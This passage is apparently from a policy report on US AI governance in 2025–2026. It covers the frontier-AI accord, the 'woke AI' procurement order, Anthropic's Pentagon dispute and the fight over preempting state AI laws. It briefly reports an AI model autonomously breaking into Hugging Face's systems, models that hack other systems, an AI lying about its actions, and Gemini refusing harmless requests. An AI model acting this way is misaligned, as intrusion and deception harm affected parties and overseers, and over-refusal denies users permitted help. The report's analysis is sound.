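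Critics told the news agency they feared the White House would politicise judgements on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

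CAISSI has always been part of the executive branch, so it never had a court's independence from the president. It had some practical protection because its technical staff worked inside a standards institute and outsiders could read their findings. Had the centre still been publishing, an informal line to the White House would have been less worrying, because outsiders might have noticed if the official account differed from the test results. ABC News notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance with the September accord. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks of AI. Sacks co-chairs that council, and its members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the accord.

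### Which concerns got through?

Order 14409 contains nothing on discrimination, civil rights or the treatment of workers. Its only employment provision is about recruiting cybersecurity specialists for the government. The terms of the accord that Basu and Duball describe don't cover those three subjects either. A 2023 White House order had covered all three subjects as well as dangerous models.

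The June order's omission of bias is weak evidence on its own. An order about hacking would probably not cover biased hiring software under any president, and this one also leaves out biological weapons. The accord is a better test because it was supposed to set out the responsibilities of frontier companies in general. Outside evaluators already examining a model's alignment could also check whether it treats job applicants differently by race, but the reported terms include no commitment to do so.

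The White House took up more of the safety camp's concerns in September than in June. Its officials had passed over loss of control in 2025, but it was now brokering promises about alignment and about models that break into other systems. However, the administration took no new power over developers, and the government's own role became smaller. The June scheme has the NSA judging models against a classified benchmark, while the September accord relies on company staff, company boards and auditors that the companies hire.

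An accelerationist government can apparently accept frontier safety when the work also serves national security or the industry's reputation. The June order offers better defences for hospitals, banks and utilities. At the September meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described safety as the way to earn trust, which helps companies that want people to use their products. Much of the ethics camp's programme is harder to adapt to these aims. Someone turned down by a lender's software needs an appeal, a regulator or a lawsuit, each of which gives an outsider power over the company. The safety camp's stronger demands, such as a power to stop a release, met the same resistance.

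### Partial success or self-regulation?

The safety camp arguably won something. The pause letter of 2023 had called for independent audits of the leading laboratories, and six major companies have now promised to bring in outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" and that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, so he is not a neutral judge. Refusing to sign might also have been risky, since people inside the laboratories feared, according to Basu, that warnings about catastrophe would come to be seen as anti-Trump politics.

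Sacks welcomed the same document as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thinks Sacks considered the job done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step because it leads towards a standard for self-regulation. The prospect of such a standard worries people who want the government to have final authority, as the pause letter had proposed.

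Some critics turned to the courts instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California computer fraud law. They argue that the model's autonomous action does not excuse the company. If a court agrees, developers could face a legal penalty for losing control of their models, which neither the June order nor the accord provides.

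Ethics organisations seem to have said little in public about the accord, which contained almost nothing for them to defend. The criticism closest to their position came from Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Pascal told NPR that reducing the harms of AI required "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers, which burdens the public.

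## How did AI alignment and content moderation come to be attacked as one censorship project?

David Sacks welcomed the accord of September 2026, which committed companies to monitoring their models' alignment. Three years earlier, a leading accelerationist had treated "alignment" as another word for censorship. According to that argument, people who wanted to stop AI from killing everyone and people who wanted to stop it from producing hate speech belonged to one movement, which had already suppressed opinions on social media. A version of the argument became federal policy in July 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to stop buying "woke AI", a hostile label for models said to be built to favour progressive views.

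### Andreessen's case against the "thought police"

Marc Andreessen made the argument most fully in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He first dismisses the fear of extinction as the belief of an apocalypse cult. He then describes the worry that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation as a newer "doomer" concern that branched off from the first and partly took it over. He lists "AI safety expert" and "AI ethicist" together as jobs whose holders are "paid to be doomers".

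The essay's main evidence comes from social media. Andreessen, who had sat on Facebook's board, wrote that governments and activists had pressed platforms for years to remove more and more posts, work the platforms call "trust and safety". He saw the same demands moving to AI under the name of alignment, and called algorithmic bias the mathematical counterpart of hate speech. He accepted that every service must block some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thought a slippery slope was inevitable, because once a company has the machinery to block some content, officials and pressure groups will keep finding new uses for it. He expected AI to become the "control layer for everything", so he thought the rules on what it may say mattered far more than the rules on what people may post.

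Andreessen also compared support for AI regulation to support for Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. In AI, he argued, the Baptists are the people who sincerely believe in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. The result would be a cartel of government-approved AI companies. This supports the censorship argument because officials can pressure a few companies more easily than many.

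Four months later his investment firm, a16z, published the manifesto that Arnold and Toner quoted. It lists "trust and safety" among the enemy's slogans, between terms used by the two camps, and calls them all names for a single campaign against technology and life, but gives no argument for this. Andreessen came closer to explaining the connection in The Free Press' interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, where he credited the political writer James Burnham with helping him rebuild his worldview. Burnham described the rise of an expert class that is assumed to know how to steer society. Someone who sees experts' claims to authority as the problem will see little difference between a moderator, a bias auditor and a researcher on runaway AI.

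The June essay made its argument without citing a specific case of AI censorship going too far, as Fortune (2023) noted, but Google provided one in February 2024.

### Gemini and the 2024 election

Google's Gemini chatbot had begun producing images of historical figures with the wrong race or sex, including Black versions of America's founders, so Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

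In December, UnHerd (2024) reported Andreessen's claim that the behaviour of AI models was "100% intentional" and that AI companies "were born woke". He said they had learned from the social media companies and decided to build their censorship machine at the start. According to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative site that campaigns against content moderation, he also said that social media censors had moved into AI to continue their work.

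Andreessen had described the government's part to the podcaster Joe Rogan in November. Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024) quotes him recalling meetings that spring at which Biden officials said that two or three large companies would dominate AI under complete government control, and that founding start-ups was pointless. He said the meetings led him to endorse Trump. When Trump chose Sacks as his AI czar in December, the announcement, quoted in Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024), said that Sacks would protect free speech online and steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship".

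Put together, these statements make an argument with three premises:

1. Training a model to refuse a request, or to answer it in an approved way, is a form of speech control.
2. The institutions and people that moderated social media are now doing this to AI, for the same political reasons.
3. Safety rules concentrate AI in a few regulated companies, which gives the state a lever over what their models say.

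If all three are true, then fighting AI regulation is a defence of free speech. That conclusion was politically useful to accelerationists because few voters care about the compliance costs of AI start-ups, while many conservatives were already angry about social media.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance raised both themes on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and "authoritarian censorship", and its growth should benefit workers.

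Much of this resembles Andreessen's essay. Vance made the bootlegger argument that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for "policing so-called misinformation", and said that protecting a child from a predator is different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government dislikes. He later brought up image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and First World War infantrymen as women, as The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation* recounts.

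Vance listed regulation and ideological bias as separate points, and in these passages he did not describe testing models for dangerous capabilities as censorship. His supporters linked the two more closely. R Street, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting European regulation, which it called both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting" (R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). Critics could now use the same phrase to attack a European rule on testing AI for catastrophic risks and one on removing false posts.

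### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed executive order 14319 on 23 July 2025, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". It gives three examples without naming the models: one changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders; another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of others; and a third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

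Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

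Each new federal contract for a language model must require compliance with both principles. If an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. Trump did not regulate the models that companies sell to other customers, and wrote that the government should hesitate to do so.

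The order is softer than its preamble suggests. It directed OMB to allow for technical limits, let vendors take different approaches and make exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can satisfy the rule on ideological judgements through disclosure, for instance by showing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They should not normally have to reveal the model's weights.

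OMB issued its guidance, memo M-26-04, in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. The memo relied mainly on paperwork. Agencies were to ask vendors for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and to require a way for users to report outputs that broke the principles. A vendor that documents its choices well therefore has a reasonable chance of complying, even if officials dislike some of its model's answers. But the principles are vague enough that a cautious company may avoid anything that could start an argument.

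### The risk framework and the congressional inquiries

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the order. One of the plan's many recommendations was that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies and state legislators use the framework as a benchmark for responsible practice, so deleting a subject from it makes that subject easier to leave out of an audit.

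The same plan called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The plan evidently treated the safety camp's technical work as separate from the ethics camp's concerns, even if accelerationists conflated the two in speeches. In December 2025 Trump also used the argument about truthful output against state AI laws, complaining in an order that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers.

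In Congress, the argument was directly linked to the fight over social media. Andreessen's 2023 essay had linked to a subpoena letter from the House Judiciary Committee Republicans' investigation of content moderation. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, then extended the investigation to AI. In December 2024, the committee's Republican staff published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. In March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for their communications with Biden officials about what AI models should and shouldn't say. Even if such letters prove nothing, a company that expects to hand over its emails about bias research may write fewer of them.

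### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a company known mainly for its concern with catastrophic risk, was labeled "woke". It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

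In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that demanded military models free of ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers and of usage policies that might limit lawful military operations. The first demand restates order 14319, but the second is unrelated to the views expressed in a model's answers.

Dario Amodei refused to give up the two restrictions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend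 a separate designation while that case continued.

The disputed terms concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not race, gender or political balance in Claude's answers. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's serious reply was that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that sells it. That argument would apply equally to a conservative supplier with the same terms. Calling Anthropic woke turned a disagreement about who controls military AI into a cultural dispute in which the president's supporters already knew which side they were on.

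The restrictions also addressed concerns of both camps. Surveillance is one of the ethics camp's main subjects, and both camps have reasons to fear weapons that act without human control. Civil liberties groups backed Anthropic in court, though few of them share its views on superintelligence.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Andreessen and his allies are right that alignment encodes values. After a language model learns from an enormous body of text, developers train it further on selected examples and on people's ratings of its answers. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), the technology writer Jon Stokes compares this to a fight over which books belong in a canon. He quotes OpenAI's admission that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Stokes objects that a small, unelected group is making moral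 choices for billions of users. The ethics camp, on the opposite political side, had made a similar complaint about the concentration of power.

Some researchers go further and argue that a model without such values is impossible. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps to assess a child for autism or attention disorders. Girls and boys may show distress differently, and teachers may interpret the same behaviour differently. A model that ignores sex could therefore repeat the pattern of missed diagnoses while appearing objective. If these researchers are right, ignoring identity is a choice with consequences, and the order's "ideological neutrality" can only replace one set of judgements with another.

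The step from "alignment encodes values" to "alignment is censorship" is much weaker. Developers may use the same training methods to stop a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen and to stop it from arguing for lower immigration, which helps explain why critics lump the two together. But the first refusal withholds a capability and the second an opinion, and a person can consistently want one and not the other. Andreessen accepts some limits, so his case depends almost entirely on a slippery-slope argument. Jacobs answers with an old legal maxim that the abuse of a thing does not rule out its proper use, since otherwise we could have no laws at all.

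The Gemini affair is poor evidence for treating alignment as the enemy. Google intended to show a variety of people in ordinary pictures, but by its own account did not intend to produce inaccurate images of popes and founders. If so, the episode shows both a company building its values into a model and a failure of alignment in the technical sense. In a podcast interview reported in Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*, Sacks came close to the safety camp's view when he warned that an AI taught to lie could then lie to people about what it is doing. Safety researchers have the same worry about deception, whether or not the lie is political.

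The claim about shared staff is partly plausible. Writing rules for a chatbot is similar to writing rules for a social network, and some people surely moved from one job to the other. But that does not make them part of the same movement as the people who warn of extinction. Jacobs points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Andreessen had treated as typical, "ain't exactly woke". The camps also rarely co-author papers, which counts against the idea of a single project, though this evidence covers published research and not company policy teams.

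Andreessen's evidence for government control over AI models under Biden is mainly his memory of private meetings. Biden's AI order gave officials no such control, though it listed discriminatory outputs among the flaws testers should look for, so the government had taken some interest in what models produce. The people who had warned that a government could use its power over AI companies to influence models later provided the best evidence that it can.

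A week after Trump signed order 14319, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies could lose contracts if their models did not fit an agency's idea of truth and neutrality. The order's text partly supports this. It names only one ideology as a dogma, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If a federal analyst asked a model whether racism helps explain a gap in mortgage approvals, the order's truth-seeking principle would require the best reading of the evidence, but a vendor might reasonably fear that an answer citing systemic racism would breach the neutrality principle.

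Defenders can answer that a government is entitled to choose what it buys, and that the order leaves private sales alone. That is a good answer if vendors can cheaply make a separate version for federal customers, but if they train one model for everybody, the government's terms will also affect what the public gets. Sacks, while still AI czar, told the a16z podcast that the real danger was "Orwellian AI", which rewrites history to suit the people in power (DeSoto, in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*). A rule that lets each administration decide which ideas count as dogma carries the same danger.

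The public seems to make distinctions that the label "woke AI" ignores. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about four reasons for adjusting a model's output: accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and showing the world as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries, and the other two had less, especially in Germany. The survey defined safety in terms of harms such as giving out instructions for weapons, so it doesn't show what people think about losing control of AI. But it suggests that an attack on Gemini's images won't necessarily turn people against safeguards on dangerous information.

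### Living with a shared label

Some safety advocates had wanted a separate name before Trump returned to office. In his essay, Andreessen describes their frustration that talk of AI risk had spread to social harms, and their half-joking proposal to call their own subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". In 2025 the American and British governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, which did little harm to these advocates' work as long as the testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic also tried to answer the charge of bias directly, each publishing tests of its models' political even-handedness in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's tests did not prevent the attack on the company four months later.

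Renaming its work could help the ethics camp less, because the government objected to the subject itself. NIST's revised research agreements had kept the word "bias" but changed what it referred to. Dunivin and colleagues kept "bias" in the name of their approach to connect it with older research on discrimination. They argued that models need to pay more attention to identity, which is almost the opposite of what order 14319 requires.

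Safety advocates could therefore avoid part of the attack by talking about security, an option ethics advocates mostly lacked. This gave the two camps different incentives, even though the same people attacked both. But talking about security didn't fully protect safety advocates. Stokes, writing for a conservative audience in 2026, still described effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research, as a mixture of "woke mores" and utilitarian calculation.

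## Why did both camps fight the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The safety camp could avoid part of the attack on "woke AI" by talking about security, but it could not avoid the moratorium that way, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules on frontier models as well as on biased hiring software.

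### What the moratorium covered

The bill that the House passed on 22 May would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that materially influences a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. A tenant-screening score built with ordinary statistics would have counted. The bill exempted laws that help companies adopt AI, criminal penalties, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

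In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed existing state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. He expected the moratorium to void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment and a Republican-sponsored Utah law requiring companies to tell consumers in some cases that they are dealing with AI. A Texas privacy law may also have been at risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. The moratorium would also have curbed frontier-safety legislation such as New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, or any new version of California's vetoed SB 1047.

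The proposed moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. When Congress has preempted state laws before, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even the tobacco industry, when it asked Congress in 1965 to preempt state rules on smoking, accepted the need for a light federal law on warning labels, as O'Donoghue (2025) notes in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless Congress also regulates private actors there. The moratorium might therefore have failed in court, but only after states had spent years unsure which of their laws they could enforce.

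### The case for preemption

Supporters had reasonable arguments for a single national rule. Companies sell the same software in every state, and following fifty sets of requirements costs money. O'Donoghue accepted that companies need separate processes for Colorado and Utah because the two states require different disclosures, and that this is harder for a start-up than for a company with a large legal department. However, she knew of no case in which obeying one state's AI law made it impossible to obey another's. Haykel also granted that preemption could spare small firms expense and confusion.

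Another argument concerns whether states or Congress should decide. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and developers release frontier models nationwide over the internet, so a strict rule in California can shape what people in Ohio get to use. An essay in Lawfare criticised state frontier bills on this ground, and asked how state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against the needs of a geopolitically crucial industry. This last point is strong against state rules on bioweapons risk but weak against rules on hiring or housing, which states have long regulated and which require no secret information.

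Supporters also invoked China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the moratorium would let American companies build technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). Alliance for the Future (2025), which lobbied for the moratorium, stressed that general laws would remain in force and continue to protect consumers.

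Most of this supports a national standard, which the moratorium did not contain. The promise about general laws was also weak in practice. A rejected job applicant can sue under an ordinary discrimination law only if someone can find out how the software reached its decision, and the moratorium threatened the state laws that require disclosure.

### What each camp stood to lose

The civil rights side of the ethics camp explained its opposition in *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The signatories feared that the moratorium would threaten Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and rules in three states that require testing or accuracy standards for face recognition. Such systems are known to have misidentified seven people, six of them Black. The signatories also feared that the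 moratorium would hamper state civil rights and consumer laws that don't mention AI. Trump had told federal agencies in April to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so state enforcement had become more important to these groups.

The safety camp had less existing law to defend, since no state had yet enacted a frontier-safety law like SB 1047. It wanted states to remain free to pass one because it had no other realistic way to get such a law. Biden's reporting requirement had ended in January, and Congress showed little interest in replacing it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said that under preemption a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than AI companies, according to the institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes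 a newspaper article in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that ten years was far too long when AI could change the world within two. Because he objected to the lack of a federal plan, his argument left room for preemption if Congress produced a good one.

### From broadband money to 99 to 1

Republicans had chosen a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real budgetary purpose out of such bills. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion federal programme for extending broadband. A later version applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, as the Insurance Journal (2025) explained. Opponents replied that the wording still put the whole $42 billion at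 risk. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the link to broadband backfired because this warning led to closer scrutiny from the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the Byrd Rule allows.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. Her main concerns were children's safety online and the Nashville music industry. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. These laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

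That condition probably cancelled the exemptions. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, worked through the example Blackburn cared about most, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from imitations of their voices. The Act's costs fall almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find the burden disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group with ties to the safety camp. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text as only adding examples to an existing exemption for general laws. Lawyers already disagreed about this before the vote, so companies could have disputed it in court afterwards.

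Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for the amendment, and Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against it.

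### Who turned the Senate?

Support for state AI laws was much narrower than the near-unanimous result suggests. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were already expected to oppose the bill, so opponents of the moratorium needed four Republicans. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, describes how Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Blackburn brought the count to 50–50 before Susan Collins joined them. Trump stayed silent overnight, and the remaining Republicans then had little reason to vote for an unpopular provision that was going to lose.

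People who could put pressure on Republicans therefore mattered most. Seventeen Republican governors had written against the moratorium, as had 40 state attorneys general from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both letters and the conservative Heritage Foundation's objection that Congress was overriding state efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses". The populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis spent 30 June urging listeners to call their senators, and Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Van Beek endorsed their account of how the moratorium failed. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her, and TIME (2025) gave more weight to criticism from children's online safety advocates. TIME's explanation fits her public statements and earlier record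 better, although Bannon's offer of support may have made it less risky for her to leave the deal.

Safety groups had helped organise some of this pressure. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) co-organised a letter from 260 state lawmakers with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. Encode AI also co-led a child-safety letter that Blackburn shared publicly. ARI offered to put journalists in touch with bereaved parents, and passed on the Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the compromise. Civil rights groups had fewer ways to reach the Republicans whose votes were in doubt. Their letters probably changed few votes that night, but gave Democrats detailed reasons not to accept the moratorium in exchange for something else.

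### The defence bill and the December order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort and Trump backed it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, pointed out that the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support.

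Much of the summer's opposition returned. More than 290 state lawmakers signed a new letter (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*), and state attorneys general sent another. Shuler (2025), president of the AFL-CIO union federation, warned Congress that preemption would roll back protections workers already had. Congress left the provision out of the NDAA.

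By then the White House had a substitute, an executive order. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported in November that a draft was circulating, and Trump signed the final version on 11 December. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. The order also revived Cruz's funding threat without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department had to list state laws it considered onerous, and states with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.

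Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, extending his attacks on disparate impact and "woke AI" to a state law. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but told them to exempt child-safety laws. The White House had evidently learned from Blackburn that it needed this exemption. It offered none for civil rights or frontier safety laws.

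The two camps criticised the order for different reasons. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference spoke of "hollow carveouts" and of people whom automated systems had wrongly denied housing, health care and jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* focused more on what Congress would do next, and called the order "fairly weak" without legislation. That judgement is legally sound, because a president cannot repeal state laws, but it may underrate how the funding threat affects a poor state deciding whether to pass a law at all. By June 2026 the order was being litigated, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

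### Who signed the letters?

The coalition letters show how far the camps worked together. The table sorts the signatories by main cause. The numbers for technology and child-protection groups are approximate because many organisations have more than one cause.

| Letter in 2025 | All signatories | Safety | Technology and rights | Unions | Child protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the House, 19 May | 141 | 2 | about 17 | 17 | 4 |
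| Civil rights letter to the Senate, June | 60 | 0 | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Child-safety letter to the Senate, 30 June | 134 | 3 | about 8 | 2 | about 60 |
| On the defence bill, 19 November | 255 | 2 | about 25 | about 20 | about 25 |

Most of the other signatories were civil rights, consumer, women's, arts and environmental groups. The safety camp was a tiny part of the coalition by number of signatories. Even that count is generous, because it includes Encode AI, which first worked on algorithmic bias and later supported SB 1047.

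The House letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (National Consumer Law Center, 2025), had signatories from both camps. ARI and Encode AI signed it, and so did DAIR, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, had rejected the pause letter in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, did not sign the House letter. It opposed the same provision by signing the child-safety letter of 30 June, which DAIR did not sign.

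Most of the reasons in the House letter were ethics-camp concerns: biased medical decisions, hiring, rents, deepfake pornography and chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. Biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure came at the end of a long list, and loss of human control did not appear. The civil rights letter left out catastrophic risks. The child-safety letter focused on families and performers, which made it easy for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to sign alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

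The clearest case of joint work was a petition that ARI ran with Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the consumer group Public Citizen. It gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks. The petition, quoted in Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025), mentions threats to young people, scams aimed at the elderly, and the worries of workers and creators. The organisers' statements, collected by MacKenzie in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, differ only in emphasis, and none mentions the risk of extinction. ARI's president, Brad Carson, defended transparency rules and protections for children and artists, while Alison Rice of Accountable Tech called the moratorium a "gift to Big Tech".

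*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary from the safety side, argues that it was honest for safety advocates to campaign on concerns that were not their main ones. It reasons that people who want to pass a bill should explain what they chiefly want from it, but people trying to stop a bad bill may point to everything wrong with it. This defence is fair because the moratorium did threaten protections in those other areas. The distinction between passing and stopping a bill also helps explain why the two camps cooperated so easily, since they did not have to decide whether bias or catastrophe deserved more attention, or what a good federal law should contain.

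Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the opposition as a rare alliance of the left, the unions and the populist right. The two camps worked together on the petition and the shared organising, but much of their other opposition was separate. There was at least one attempt at a common programme. In July, Encode AI, Common Sense Media and other child-safety campaigners sent Congress a letter asking for both testing of AI models before release and human review of automated decisions about jobs and health care. The AI Now Institute signed it. But the letter was a list of principles, and no bill forced the signatories to choose between them.

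The camps differed in how far they would go in opposing preemption, even while they were winning. On 25 June, ARI signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter telling the Senate that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. A month later, Demand Progress sent Trump a new letter declaring united opposition to preemption of state AI laws in general. Encode AI signed again, but ARI did not. In November, ARI also did not sign Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), although it campaigned separately against the defence-bill provision.

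The signature of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) may be missing for many reasons, but its publications suggest one. Haykel had written in June that preemption was not necessarily harmful. In November, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised copying California's new frontier-safety law into federal law, because a company could comply while promising almost nothing. ARI preferred the RAISE Act's requirement of reasonable safeguards. Its argument was about which federal frontier rules would be good enough. Other groups were defending laws on hiring, housing and credit, which even excellent frontier rules would not have replaced. The Great American AI Act later tested that difference.

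## Did they stay together when Congress offered frontier rules in exchange for preemption?

The two camps gave up nothing by opposing the 2025 moratorium, because it offered them nothing. In 2026 members of Congress drafted bills that would override state AI laws but also create federal rules, mainly for frontier developers. Such a trade strains an alliance more, because one partner may want what Congress is offering while the other bears the losses.

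### An invented bargain

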